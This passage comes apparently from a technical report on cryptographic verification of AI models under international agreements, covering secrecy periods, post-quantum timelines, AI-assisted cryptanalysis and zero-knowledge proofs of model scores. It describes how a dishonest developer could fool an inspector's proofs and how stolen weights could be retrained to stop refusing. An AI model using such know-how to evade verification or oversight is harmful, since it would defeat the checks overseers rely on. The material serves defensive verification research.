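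Another approach relies on quantum physics. Chakraborty (2026), in *From Claws to Conferences*, gives a protocol that lets a group of people agree on a secret key using quantum devices they don't have to trust. Earlier group protocols had to keep the devices from communicating during each round, for example by placing them far apart. Chakraborty instead assumes that the devices can't solve Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem about noisy equations, while the protocol is running. Researchers believe LWE is hard even for quantum computers.

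In each round, the devices commit to a value and then receive one of two questions about it. Answers to both questions are used for testing, but only answers to the first also supply bits of the key. A device that could solve LWE in time could prepare answers to both questions and pass the tests while producing bits that an eavesdropper already knew. If nobody can solve LWE during the run, the final key is almost perfectly random even to someone with all the public messages and unlimited computing power, so solving LWE the next day is too late. The group can use the key as a one-time pad.

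The guarantee doesn't cover a key that leaks later, or secrets that nobody erased from the devices or from the computer that ran the tests. It also requires that the devices can't send anything to the eavesdropper during the run. Chakraborty calls the result a proof of principle, since the protocol produces no key once the devices fail more than about one test in a trillion. The protocol also assumes that everyone in the group is honest, so it could protect files on their way to an isolated cluster from an eavesdropper, but not from an inspector who was a member of the group.

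## How long AI secrets and compliance records must hold out

An ordinary encrypted link does no lasting harm if the secret is worthless by the time anybody can read it, because premise H3, that the break comes within the secrecy period, is then false. The 2027 checkpoint example was based on the assumptions that the weights would be worth stealing for ten years and that the break would come in 2034. Real secrecy periods range from months to more than a century, and the events of late 2026 have made the break date harder to guess.

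### Weights and methods

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have recently matched the best closed ones within a year, and often within months. Someone who decrypted the 2027 checkpoint in 2034 would probably get a worse model than the free ones available then. By this measure, the weights need about two years of secrecy rather than ten, and the secrecy condition holds with more than four years to spare.

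But the agreement itself could make stolen weights lose their value more slowly. Open models catch up because developers are free to train and release them. Suppose states restrict the release of very capable models, and the 2027 checkpoint is acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. If nobody has been allowed to publish a comparable model by 2040, the weights are still worth stealing, so they have to stay secret for as long as the restriction lasts.

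Old weights can also reveal information that stays valuable after the model is obsolete. Models memorise some of their training data, so the weights may need protecting for as long as the records in that data do. An attacker can use an old model to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then try them on its successors.

A reasonable guess is that most training methods need to stay secret for two to five years. They often become known without any codebreaking, because staff change jobs and competitors find the same answer independently, as Schrottenloher did with the secret quantum circuits. But a method can outlast the weights it produced, since a developer may use a trick from 2027 in every model until 2032. Trade secret law sets no fixed term and protects information for as long as it stays secret and is valuable because it is secret. A proof about a model's score needn't contain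 the training methods, but the training records in Shavit's scheme do.

### Personal and state records

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, protects personal data while the person is alive and leaves the data of the dead to national law. American health privacy rules cover medical records until 50 years after death. If the training data include the records of a patient who is ten in 2027 and dies at 85, the American protection ends in 2152. The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, but a developer can't erase an encrypted copy in a foreign inspector's archive.

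State secrets can last nearly as long. Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 required officials to set declassification at 10 years if they couldn't name an earlier date, or at up to 25 years for more sensitive material. Agencies could keep some older records secret for 50 years. The limit was normally 75 years for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A separate law covers nuclear weapon designs and sets no expiry date.

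An AI audit could easily involve such material. An intelligence agency that fine-tunes a model on its own reports may be putting information about its sources in the training data. The inspector's test prompts may need protection too, since good questions about weapons of mass destruction reveal what the inspector knows.

An audit transcript has to stay secret for as long as the longest-lived secret in it, even though nearly all the data an audit touches is checkpoints, settings and performance figures, few of which matter after two years. If 99.9% of a training set is public web text and the rest is hospital records, somebody who decrypts it in 2060 will look for the hospital records. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between AI chips for confidential analysis. A recording of that traffic could contain both weights and users' conversations, so it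 would need protecting for as long as the conversations. If a developer can keep short-lived and long-lived secrets apart and send the inspector only the short-lived ones, the transcript needs protecting only for that shorter time.

### How long people rely on a proof

A one-off check needs soundness for a day. Yearly audits need it for a day each if the developer makes a fresh commitment every time. In the earlier example, however, the developer reused one commitment from 2027 to 2035, so that commitment had to stay binding for eight years.

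Disputes about past conduct can arise years later. The US government generally has five years to sue for a civil fine. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, so a proof from 2027 might still be used as evidence in 2037.

Treaties can last much longer. The INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, was in force from 1988 to 2019. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it, and the two sides were still arguing about the missile in question when the treaty ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has no end date. A compliance record under an agreement like these might still need to be convincing after 30 years.

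That is longer than most classified documents are kept secret, but the two sides can cover it in stages by renewing the timestamps. Nobody can renew the protection on a ciphertext that a rival has already archived.

### What the official schedules assume

Governments have set dates for retiring the cryptography that a quantum computer could break. These dates are deadlines for defenders, with some extra time because large organisations move slowly, and not forecasts of when the cryptography will be broken. NIST, the American standards institute, plans to discourage 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid it after 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA. Under a stricter executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must convert their most valuable systems by 31 December 2030 for key establishment, which is how computers agree on encryption keys, and by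 31 December 2031 for digital signatures, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

The rules for military and intelligence systems are tighter still. The NSA (2026) announced in October that new commercial products for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older systems that can't must be removed by 2030. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, while an EU roadmap set targets of 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for as many others as possible.

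These dates depend on estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be, and the estimates keep falling. For 256-bit elliptic curves, the recent figures described earlier range from just under half a million physical qubits down to possibly 10,000. For 2048-bit RSA, *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate by Gidney of under a million. The same site lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on real hardware. The hardware therefore has a very long way to go, but better designs alone have made the required machine much smaller. A developer who took 2034 as the break date would be guessing how quickly both the hardware and the designs will improve.

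### Two factoring records in sixteen days

Ordinary computers have been setting factoring records too. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* gives its length as 862 bits and its strength as roughly that of a 74-bit key. Scientific American noted conflicting reports about whether AI had helped.

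In the next record, announced on 19 September in *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. This result is not open to the same doubt, because Weis printed the two factors and anyone can check them by multiplying. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once.

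RSA keys in use today normally have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number with the best published algorithm takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That comes to about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. By the same formula, a 1024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or around 900 GPU-years. Any large AI developer could do that in a month or so on 10,000 GPUs if the work divides well. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents have since found two ways to reduce the work further, while 2048-bit keys remain secure. We should assume that anyone who recorded a message protected by a 1024-bit key will soon be able to read it.

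The record stood at 829 bits in 2020 and has since grown by about ten bits a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to reach 2,048. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers 2048-bit RSA out of reach for ordinary computers. But the estimate from the growth rate only covers the known algorithm on faster hardware. A secret that has to last until 2102 needs a stronger assurance, because somebody could find a better algorithm at any point in those 75 years.

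### What AI has found

The attack on HAWK, the candidate signature scheme, was a better algorithm of this kind. Anthropic estimates that finding it cost about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. One of the two AI agents that worked on the key idea had rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. HAWK's designers had to double the size of its keys to restore its strength, which would have removed much of its appeal.

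A state that wants a rival's secrets could easily pay for thousands of these $100,000 searches. However, HAWK was a new scheme that nobody had deployed. For about the same price, the same model made much less progress against AES, which has been the standard cipher since 2001 and is one of the most closely studied. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so it is no threat to anyone. So in July it was reasonable to think that AI would mainly endanger schemes that few people had examined.

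On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the schemes. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

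Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American agencies also said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". An attack that works but is expensive would explain both the urgency and the reassurance, since people would use it first on recorded messages worth the expense. Outsiders can only guess, because the companies are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Both companies now plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

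A developer with long-lived secrets should therefore stop counting on RSA or elliptic curves to last until 2034. Access to the findings is restricted, but other laboratories may well repeat them. If open models catch up in cryptanalysis as fast as they do in other fields, many more people could repeat them within a year or two. The same progress that makes old weights worthless would then make old medical records breakable sooner. The inspector has a different worry, because some of the first people to learn of these weaknesses work for AI developers. Those developers are the provers, so the earlier questions about secret breaks apply directly to them.

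The new weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but in November Anthropic released a quantum attack on some problems about module lattices, the regular grids of points on which several of those standards rely. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such reports, found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it doesn't break them. But the computation it needs grows much more slowly than expected as keys get larger, and CIRG thinks improvements are likely soon. The group still recommends continuing the transition to the new standards, since a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they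 replace. The new standards look safe enough for weights that matter until 2029, but nobody can give the same assurance for a patient's records that must stay secret until 2152.

### Why encryption usually comes first

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the White House's June order, gives agencies a year less to replace key establishment than to replace signatures. One good reason to put encryption first is "harvest now, decrypt later", in which adversaries store encrypted data until they can break the encryption. The order names this as a risk, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data. An organisation that replaces its encryption a year late lets them collect another year of messages, whereas replacing its signatures a year late does no harm if nobody can break the old ones by then.

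A recorded message is safe only if

date sent + secrecy period < break date.

If the old encryption is broken on 1 March 2034, a secret that must last two years is safe only if it was sent before March 2032. For a ten-year secret the cut-off was March 2024, and for a 25-year secret it was March 2009. For a 75-year secret it was 1959, about 17 years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method of key exchange, so no message that relied on such methods was sent early enough. The official deadlines don't solve this, because an agency that sends a 25-year secret under the old encryption on the last day of 2030 needs that encryption to hold until the end of 2055.

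Some signing keys are an exception, because they may have to resist forgery for as long as a device is in use. Many devices accept new firmware (their built-in software) only if its signature can be verified with a public key fixed in the hardware. The NSA warns that these keys may be difficult or impossible to update after the device is sold, and calls the wider danger "trust now, exploit later".

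Inspectors of AI chips would depend on keys like these. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that show where they are by responding to servers around the world, using a private key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Someone who broke the signature scheme could do the same without touching the chip, by computing the private key from the public one. If a chip is in service from 2027 to 2035, its signatures must remain unforgeable until 2035, even if each location report matters for only a day. The operator can probably replace the chip's encryption with a software update in 2030, but the manufacturer has to choose the right signature scheme before making the chip.

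A forged signature can also expose secrets. An attacker who could sign false firmware might be able to make a chip copy out the weights in its memory. In that case, keeping the weights secret requires the signature scheme to remain unforgeable for as long as the chip holds anything worth stealing.

### The periods side by side

The periods in the table run from June 2027. The figures for weights, methods and chips are rough judgements, and the personal records are the ten-year-old patient's.

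| Secret or record | What sets the period | Years needed | Must last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrets** | | | |
| Weights, if others may release similar models | Open models catching up | 1–2 | 2028–2029 |
| Weights, if the agreement restricts such releases | Life of the restriction | 10–30 | 2037–2057 |
| Training methods | Rediscovery and staff moves | 2–5 | 2029–2032 |
| Ordinary classified data | US classification order | 10–25 | 2037–2052 |
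| Human sources and key weapon concepts | Exceptions in the same order | 50–75 | 2077–2102 |
| Personal data under the GDPR | The person's lifetime | 75 | 2102 |
| Medical records under US rules | 50 years after death | 125 | 2152 |
| **Records** | | | |
| Proof for a one-off check | Day of checking | 0 | 2027 |
| Weight commitment reused in yearly audits | Last audit | 8 | 2035 |
| Signing key fixed in a chip | Chip's working life | 8 | 2035 |
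| Proof kept for disputes | EU documentation rule | 10 | 2037 |
| Proof kept for the life of a treaty | Treaty like the INF | About 30, in renewable stages | 2057 |

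## Choosing assumptions for AI compliance proofs

Once the developer and the inspector know roughly how long each secret and record has to last, they still have to choose the hard problem their proof relies on. That choice depends mostly on the commitment scheme. Xia and colleagues point out that the interactive part of a proof and its commitments are largely independent, so engineers can pair the same prover with very different commitments. A proof system's name can therefore mislead readers about which hard problem it relies on. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) compares 15 systems in a table that marks Marlin as safe against quantum computers, but its text correctly lists Marlin among the systems that rely on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break.

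### Four families of proof

Pairing schemes use an extra operation on elliptic curves that lets a verifier check a product of hidden numbers, which makes the proofs very short. Lattice schemes rely on how hard it is to find very short steps between points of a high-dimensional grid.

| Family | What soundness rests on | Is hiding permanent? | Quantum computers | Cost in current AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
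| Discrete-logarithm commitments, no trusted setup | Discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve | Yes, perfectly, with truly random masks; no idealisation needed | Break soundness but not hiding | 41–59 seconds for 512 tokens, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters |
| Pairing schemes with trusted setup | Related elliptic-curve problems, and the destruction of the setup's secrets | Yes, if the design adds random masks and the public numbers are well formed | Break soundness but not hiding | 270 seconds for 64 tokens, 0.27 billion parameters |
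| Hash-based proofs | Nobody being able to find collisions | Statistically, if the hash behaves like a random function and the masks cover every opened value | No efficient attack known | 450 seconds per response, 0.6 billion parameters, checking only samples |
| Lattice-based proofs | Short vectors being hard to find | Depends on the parameters; statistical versions need no idealisation but take more space | No efficient attack known, but less certain since November 2026 | No system at this scale |

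In every family, a proof that uses the Fiat-Shamir method to avoid interaction also depends on the hash function that picks the challenges.

The figures come from different models, machines and claims, so they show only what people have managed so far. Xia and colleagues measured the pairing figure themselves, using a system called DeepProve, which also needed five to eight minutes of one-off setup. DeepProve's developers report up to 86 tokens a minute for the same model on other hardware.

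Xia and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running one block of a transformer, the design behind most language models, through the same prover with different commitments. Switching from elliptic curves to hashes made the proof about seven times larger, at 6.6 megabytes, but cut proving time from about 14 seconds to 9 and checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4. The hash version also used a different number system, which may explain some of the speedup. Hash-based proofs needn't be slow, but they are less mature. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could handle a large language model from end to end, and they describe lattice-based systems as emerging.

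### How zkLLMPoT hides a row of weights

The protocol of Liang and colleagues belongs to the discrete-logarithm family and makes a Pedersen commitment to each row of weights. For a row with weights w₁ to wₘ, the developer picks a random number *r*, called a blinder, and sends

C = g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · … · gₘ^wₘ · h^r.

Each column has its own public number. Without the last factor, C would depend only on the weights, and anyone who guessed a row could confirm the guess. A rival couldn't try every possible row, but if it suspected that the developer had started from a known open model and left parts of it unchanged, it could compute commitments to that model's rows and look for matches. The blinder prevents this because every possible row fits C with exactly one value of *r*, so the hiding is perfect. A model with 1.3 billion weights in rows of 4,096 has about 320,000 rows, and blinding them all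 takes only about 10 megabytes of physical randomness.

The inspector picks random multipliers, and both sides use them to combine the row commitments into one. The blinders combine in the same way, so the result is still masked. The developer then proves that the combined row gives the required number, without revealing that row or opening any of the original ones.

Perfect hiding also affects what the developer has to prove. Every checkpoint of the right size fits the commitments with some choice of blinders, so the claim that "some weights fit these commitments and reach this score" is true whenever any weights of that size could reach the score. Liang and colleagues define soundness as the rejection of false statements, which rules out very little here. The inspector needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that the developer has such weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability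 of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) illustrates the difference with the hash function SHA-256. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as digests, so some inputs must collide, but knowing that collisions exist doesn't mean knowing one. Liang and colleagues' main theorem starts from "the checkpoint committed" before the prompts, so it assumes that the developer had one.

### Three error bounds and one assumption

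A cheating developer can lie about a sum, a table lookup or the contents of a commitment. Liang and colleagues bound the chance that each lie succeeds, and only the bound for commitments depends on a computational problem being hard to solve.

Sums matter because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Suppose a sum has two terms, 3 and 5, and the developer falsely claims that they add up to 9, working modulo 23. The line through the true terms is 3 + 2x, but the developer has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, such as 3 + 3x. The inspector then picks a random *x* from 0 to 22. The two lines agree only at x = 0, so the false claim goes undetected at this step one time in 23. For any other *x*, the developer's line gives a value that differs from the one fixed by its commitment, so the developer would have to open the commitment falsely to avoid detection.

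A sum of eight million terms takes 23 such rounds, each halving the number of terms. The real protocol works modulo a prime near 2²⁵⁵, so the chance that a false claim passes every round by luck is below 2⁻²⁴⁸. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a public table, with an error below 2⁻²²⁰. A full proof for a model of this size combines about 1,200 to 1,900 of these arguments, with a total error below 2⁻²⁰⁹.

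The remaining risk is a false opening. Liang and colleagues put the chance of computing the necessary discrete logarithm at about 2⁻¹²⁸, and add the same probability for the argument that proves openings. The total is about 2⁻¹²⁷, or 127 bits of security. No future discovery can change the 2⁻²⁰⁹, because it depends only on chance. The 127 bits are an estimate based on the attacks known today, and they provide no security against a developer who can compute discrete logarithms.

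Mistakes in translating a model into arithmetic are a separate risk. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest prover can exploit numbers that wrap around. Suppose the developer must prove that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with remainder 1, and the inspector checks only that twice the quotient plus the remainder equals 7. Modulo 23, a quotient of 15 with remainder 0 also passes, because twice 15 is 30, which equals 7 modulo 23. The proof must therefore also limit the size of the quotient. If this limit is missing, a developer who notices can cheat without breaking any assumption in the table.

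### What the prototype measured

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report these costs on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020:

- Committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds, once per checkpoint.
- Proving a result on one 512-token sequence takes 41 to 59 seconds.
- Checking the proof takes less than half a second.
- The proof takes up 17 to 20 megabytes.

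Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. For the smaller models, more than half the proving time is spent on softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions.

These are estimates of what a full proof would take. The prototype ran the main operations separately on made-up numbers, in tables of the same size as those in the public models. Liang and colleagues then added up the times, weighted by how often each model uses each operation, and interpolated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. They didn't time a complete proof about a real checkpoint. The protocol proves the score of a copy of the model with rounded weights, so the two sides need to agree that the copy is close enough to the original.

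A more important limitation for a treaty is that Liang and colleagues require secrecy only against an auditor who follows the procedure and tries to learn more from the transcript afterwards. A rival state's inspector might choose challenges that aren't random. The two sides can prevent this by tossing coins together to produce the challenges.

### The same assumption in 2023

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, had already imagined an AI company proving to a government agency how it had trained a model. The company and the agency would agree on the network's structure and the training procedure, and the company would prove that it had carried out each update correctly on data it had committed to.

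The hardest part to prove was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because it doesn't fit the additions and multiplications that proofs handle well. Sun and colleagues had the prover commit separately to the size and sign of each number. This also meant the prover didn't have to follow the order of training, so it could group similar calculations from different layers and steps into one proof. For an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters, proving one update on 64 images took less than a second. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates would take about a day.

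The network was more than a hundred times smaller than the models in Liang and colleagues' study, which avoids the computation needed for training by proving only a score. Both systems use Pedersen commitments in the same layout, so their soundness depends on the same hard problem, even though three years of progress made the models much larger.

### A hash-based design and its leak

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system without elliptic curves that lets customers check that a company used the model it advertised. The company treats each row of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, calculates a longer row of that polynomial's values, and hashes the columns of the resulting table into one digest. Many hash-based proofs work similarly and publicly reveal a few columns each time.

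A fixed commitment of this kind can leak even if nobody breaks the hash function. Suppose a row holds one weight, 3, and the developer adds one random number, 5, as padding. Modulo 11, the table contains the values of 3 + 5x, which are 8 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Either value alone is consistent with every possible weight, but anyone who sees both can solve for the line and recover the 3. Song shows that repeated public openings eventually reveal a whole row in this way. *FlashProve-Next* prevents this by keeping the opened columns secret and proving, inside the larger proof, that they match the digest.

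That solution suits a company that answers an unlimited number of customers. For a treaty with a fixed number of audits, extra padding may be enough. If each of ten yearly audits opens 128 columns, the developer needs at least 1,280 random numbers per row, which adds about a third to a row of 4,096 weights.

For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Song's one-off setup proof took an hour on a consumer graphics card. A proof about one response took 450 seconds on a larger card and was 8 megabytes long. But the system checks only random samples of the calculation. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, which is too lenient for an inspector who cares about the exact score. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires more than six times as many samples.

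This design's secrecy is currently weaker than its soundness. The setup proof generates its masks from a short encryption key, so its zero knowledge is only computational. Song also lists the zero-knowledge proof for the faster version as unfinished. When "post-quantum" describes a proof system, it often refers to soundness, so a developer with long-lived secrets has to check hiding separately.

### Combining assumptions

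Brassard and colleagues suggest two ways to combine commitment schemes. Repeating the proof with each scheme protects the verifier, because a prover must break every scheme to cheat. Splitting each secret bit across the schemes protects the prover's secrets, because an attacker must break all of them to read the bit.

Repetition weakens secrecy because a reader needs to break only the weakest scheme. Splitting makes cheating easier because changing one piece changes the secret, which is the exclusive-or of the pieces. For two bits, the exclusive-or is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the developer splits a 1 into 0 and 1, a reader who uncovers only the 0 learns nothing about the secret, but a cheat who can change only that 0 to a 1 turns the secret from 1 into 0.

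A third arrangement avoids this drawback by combining three schemes with the secret-sharing method Adi Shamir published in 1979. To commit to 3, the developer picks a random number, such as 5, and takes three points on the line 3 + 5x modulo 11, which are 8, 2 and 7. The developer commits to each point under a different scheme. One point reveals nothing about the 3. If a cheat changes one point, the three no longer lie on a line and the verifier rejects them. Learning the 3 or changing it undetected therefore requires breaking two of the schemes.

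Suppose that scheme A breaks in 2034, B in 2041 and C in 2050, and that each break destroys both hiding and binding.

| Arrangement | To cheat, break | To read, break | Binding lasts until | Hiding lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat under A and B | Both | Either | 2041 | 2034 |
| Split between A and B | Either | Both | 2034 | 2041 |
| Share among A, B and C | Any two | Any two | 2041 | 2041 |

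Sharing is the most robust, but the developer would have to prove a calculation about weights spread across three unrelated schemes, which would take a great deal of computation for billions of weights. Repetition is simpler, and it doesn't weaken secrecy if every scheme hides unconditionally. Splitting likewise doesn't weaken binding if every scheme binds unconditionally. A developer who wants permanent secrecy should therefore repeat the proof with masked commitments.

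Pedersen and hash-based commitments make a good pair because Shor's algorithm breaks only the Pedersen scheme. The developer must make both commitments before it sees the prompts. If one scheme is later broken, the other still shows that a file fixed in advance reached the score. But the inspector may not know which scheme to trust, so a later audit can't safely rely on only one commitment. Two proofs offer little extra protection if they share faulty code, so different teams should write the software for each.

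### Who bears which risk

With masked commitments, the inspector risks accepting a false claim, while with encrypted commitments, the developer risks having its secrets read later. Brassard and colleagues distinguish "daring" cheats, who make an illegal move that will almost certainly expose them, from "lucky" ones, who stumble on a useful number and can use it undetected. A developer cheating with masked commitments and an inspector reading encrypted ones could both be lucky, and the victim may never find out. But the developer must succeed by the time of verification, while the inspector can keep trying afterwards.

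Brassard and colleagues didn't say which party it is better to trust, remarking that "it sure is nice to have the choice". A treaty complicates that choice because each state is a prover in its own data centres and a verifier in its rival's. Suppose one state is secretly better at codebreaking. It can cheat while the other can't if both use masked commitments, and it can read the other's secrets if both use encrypted ones, so the weaker state is at a disadvantage either way.

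The damage from a false proof is also easier to limit than the damage from exposed weights. An inspector who doubts a proof can demand a new one or count chips, but nobody can recall weights that a rival has already decrypted. The inspector also has its own reason to want the weights to stay secret, because a thief could retrain the 2027 checkpoint to answer the dangerous requests that the agreement required it to refuse, then use it against the inspector's country.

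### When to favour secrecy and when to favour soundness

Permanent secrecy with temporary soundness makes the most sense when the secret will matter for decades, the inspector needs an answer only once, and other evidence can limit the damage from a false proof. Without permanent secrecy, the developer would have to trust that no future mathematician will find a way to recover the secret from the proof. The inspector has to judge only whether the developer can forge a proof on the day of verification. Hospital records in training data and restricted weights both meet these conditions.

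The reverse choice makes sense when the secrets will soon be worthless but people will rely on the claim for decades. A developer who plans to publish its weights in a year loses little by using encrypted commitments. A later break of the encryption would even help the inspector, because anyone could then read the committed file and rerun the test. A developer who expects this has a good reason not to lie.

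The best reason to want a strict proof is that the developer might have secretly broken the cryptographic assumption before making the proof. Renewed timestamps can't help in that case. They can otherwise keep an argument convincing for decades, so long reliance alone doesn't require a strict proof. In principle, a developer could turn a protocol like zkLLMPoT into a strict proof by encrypting every weight and intermediate result separately with ElGamal and proving the openings without a computational assumption. Soundness would then no longer depend on discrete logarithms, and a false claim could pass only by chance. The commitments to 1.3 billion weights would grow from about 15 megabytes to about 125 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but possible.

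The developer probably wouldn't agree, because since the warnings of December 2026 it has to assume that somebody may soon be able to read anything encrypted with elliptic curves. A developer that secretly knew how to break elliptic curves would refuse, but so would an honest one, so the inspector learns little from a refusal. Adding a hash-based proof is a better compromise, because it protects against a secret attack on elliptic curves without putting the weights at risk.

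### A one-off check in June 2027

In this design, the inspector needs a reliable answer on 14 June 2027, and the weights must stay secret until at least 2037. The two sides could proceed as follows:

1. The developer commits to its weights twice, with Pedersen row commitments and with a statistically hiding hash-based commitment. It takes all its masks from physical randomness.
2. The inspector sends 1,000 test prompts.
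3. The developer proves its score under both commitments. The two sides toss coins together for the challenges, and the inspector sets a deadline that evening.
4. The inspector accepts only if both proofs pass, and records the verdict. Nobody relies on the commitments again.

For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the Pedersen commitment takes about three minutes on one A100. At 50 seconds per prompt, the proofs take about 14 hours on one processor, or eight minutes on a hundred if the work divides well. At Song's rate for a model half that size, the hash-based proofs would take 125 hours on one processor, or 75 minutes on a hundred, and a stricter check would take several times longer. Leading models are much larger, and nobody has published measurements at that scale.

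Combining the proofs greatly increases the inspector's confidence. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that the developer could compute discrete logarithms left about a 1 in 41 chance that an accepted claim was false. If there is also a 1% chance that the developer can forge the hash-based proof, and the two are independent, the chance of a false claim falls to about 1 in 4,000. They may not be fully independent, since an AI system good enough to find one attack may also find the other.

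A break in 2034 would affect neither the verdict nor the secrecy of the Pedersen commitments. The developer's remaining risk comes from the hash-based proof, so the developer should insist on a proof system whose zero-knowledge property has a finished security proof. If no such system is ready by June 2027, the two sides could replace the hash-based proof with a test in an isolated cluster, which would mean trusting hardware instead of relying on the hardness of a second problem.

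### An audit record for ten years

Now suppose courts and new member states must be able to check the evidence until June 2037. The hash-based proof becomes the main one, in a non-interactive form that third parties can verify. The Pedersen proof is still useful as a second check, but if somebody publishes an attack on elliptic curves in 2028, anyone checking the evidence after that may reasonably suspect that the developer already knew of the attack in 2027.

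The developer and the inspector's government each keep the whole file and a signed receipt for its digest. They renew the timestamp with a new hash function in 2032, or earlier if the old one weakens. They also choose parameters with proven security and avoid relying on the conjectures that failed in 2025. A thousand 8-megabyte proofs take up about 8 gigabytes, so the larger size of hash-based proofs hardly matters. If the developer will also use the commitment for yearly audits, it adds enough padding in 2027 to cover every audit.

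Some claims depend on human judgement. Experts may have to decide whether an answer gives real help with a weapon, and the developer may not want the inspector to see the answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge arguments are impossible in general when a claim depends on outside judgements. It also shows that they become possible if the judge signs each judgement, with a construction that assumes only collision-resistant hash functions. This construction suits a long-lived record because it doesn't rely on elliptic curves. But the judge sees every answer, and later readers have to trust that the signing key was secure when the two sides made the record.

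A fuller record would cover training as well as the final test. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that the developer publish hashes of its design, data and initial weights before training, then hashes of intermediate results at every step. The inspector's own devices would separately hash the traffic between computers. When the inspector picks a step, the developer would repeat it and prove in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. But it expects a working prototype to take about three years from June 2026, which is too late for the 2027 checkpoint.

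Their plan would need changes for a ten-year record. The first set of hashes has no random salt, so a rival who guessed the developer's design could confirm the guess, as with an unblinded row of weights. The plan also hashes the intermediate results with Poseidon, a 2019 function that is efficient inside proofs. After what happened to HAWK, a long-lived record should also have a digest from an older, better-studied function such as SHA-256.

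Waiting to make the proofs would be riskier than either of these problems. The developer can answer a challenge only if it can repeat the old calculation exactly, including the rounding errors, which depend on the chips and software used. By 2037 it may no longer have either. Soon after training ends, the two sides should therefore choose which steps to check, make the proofs while the original machines still work, and store them with the rest of the record.
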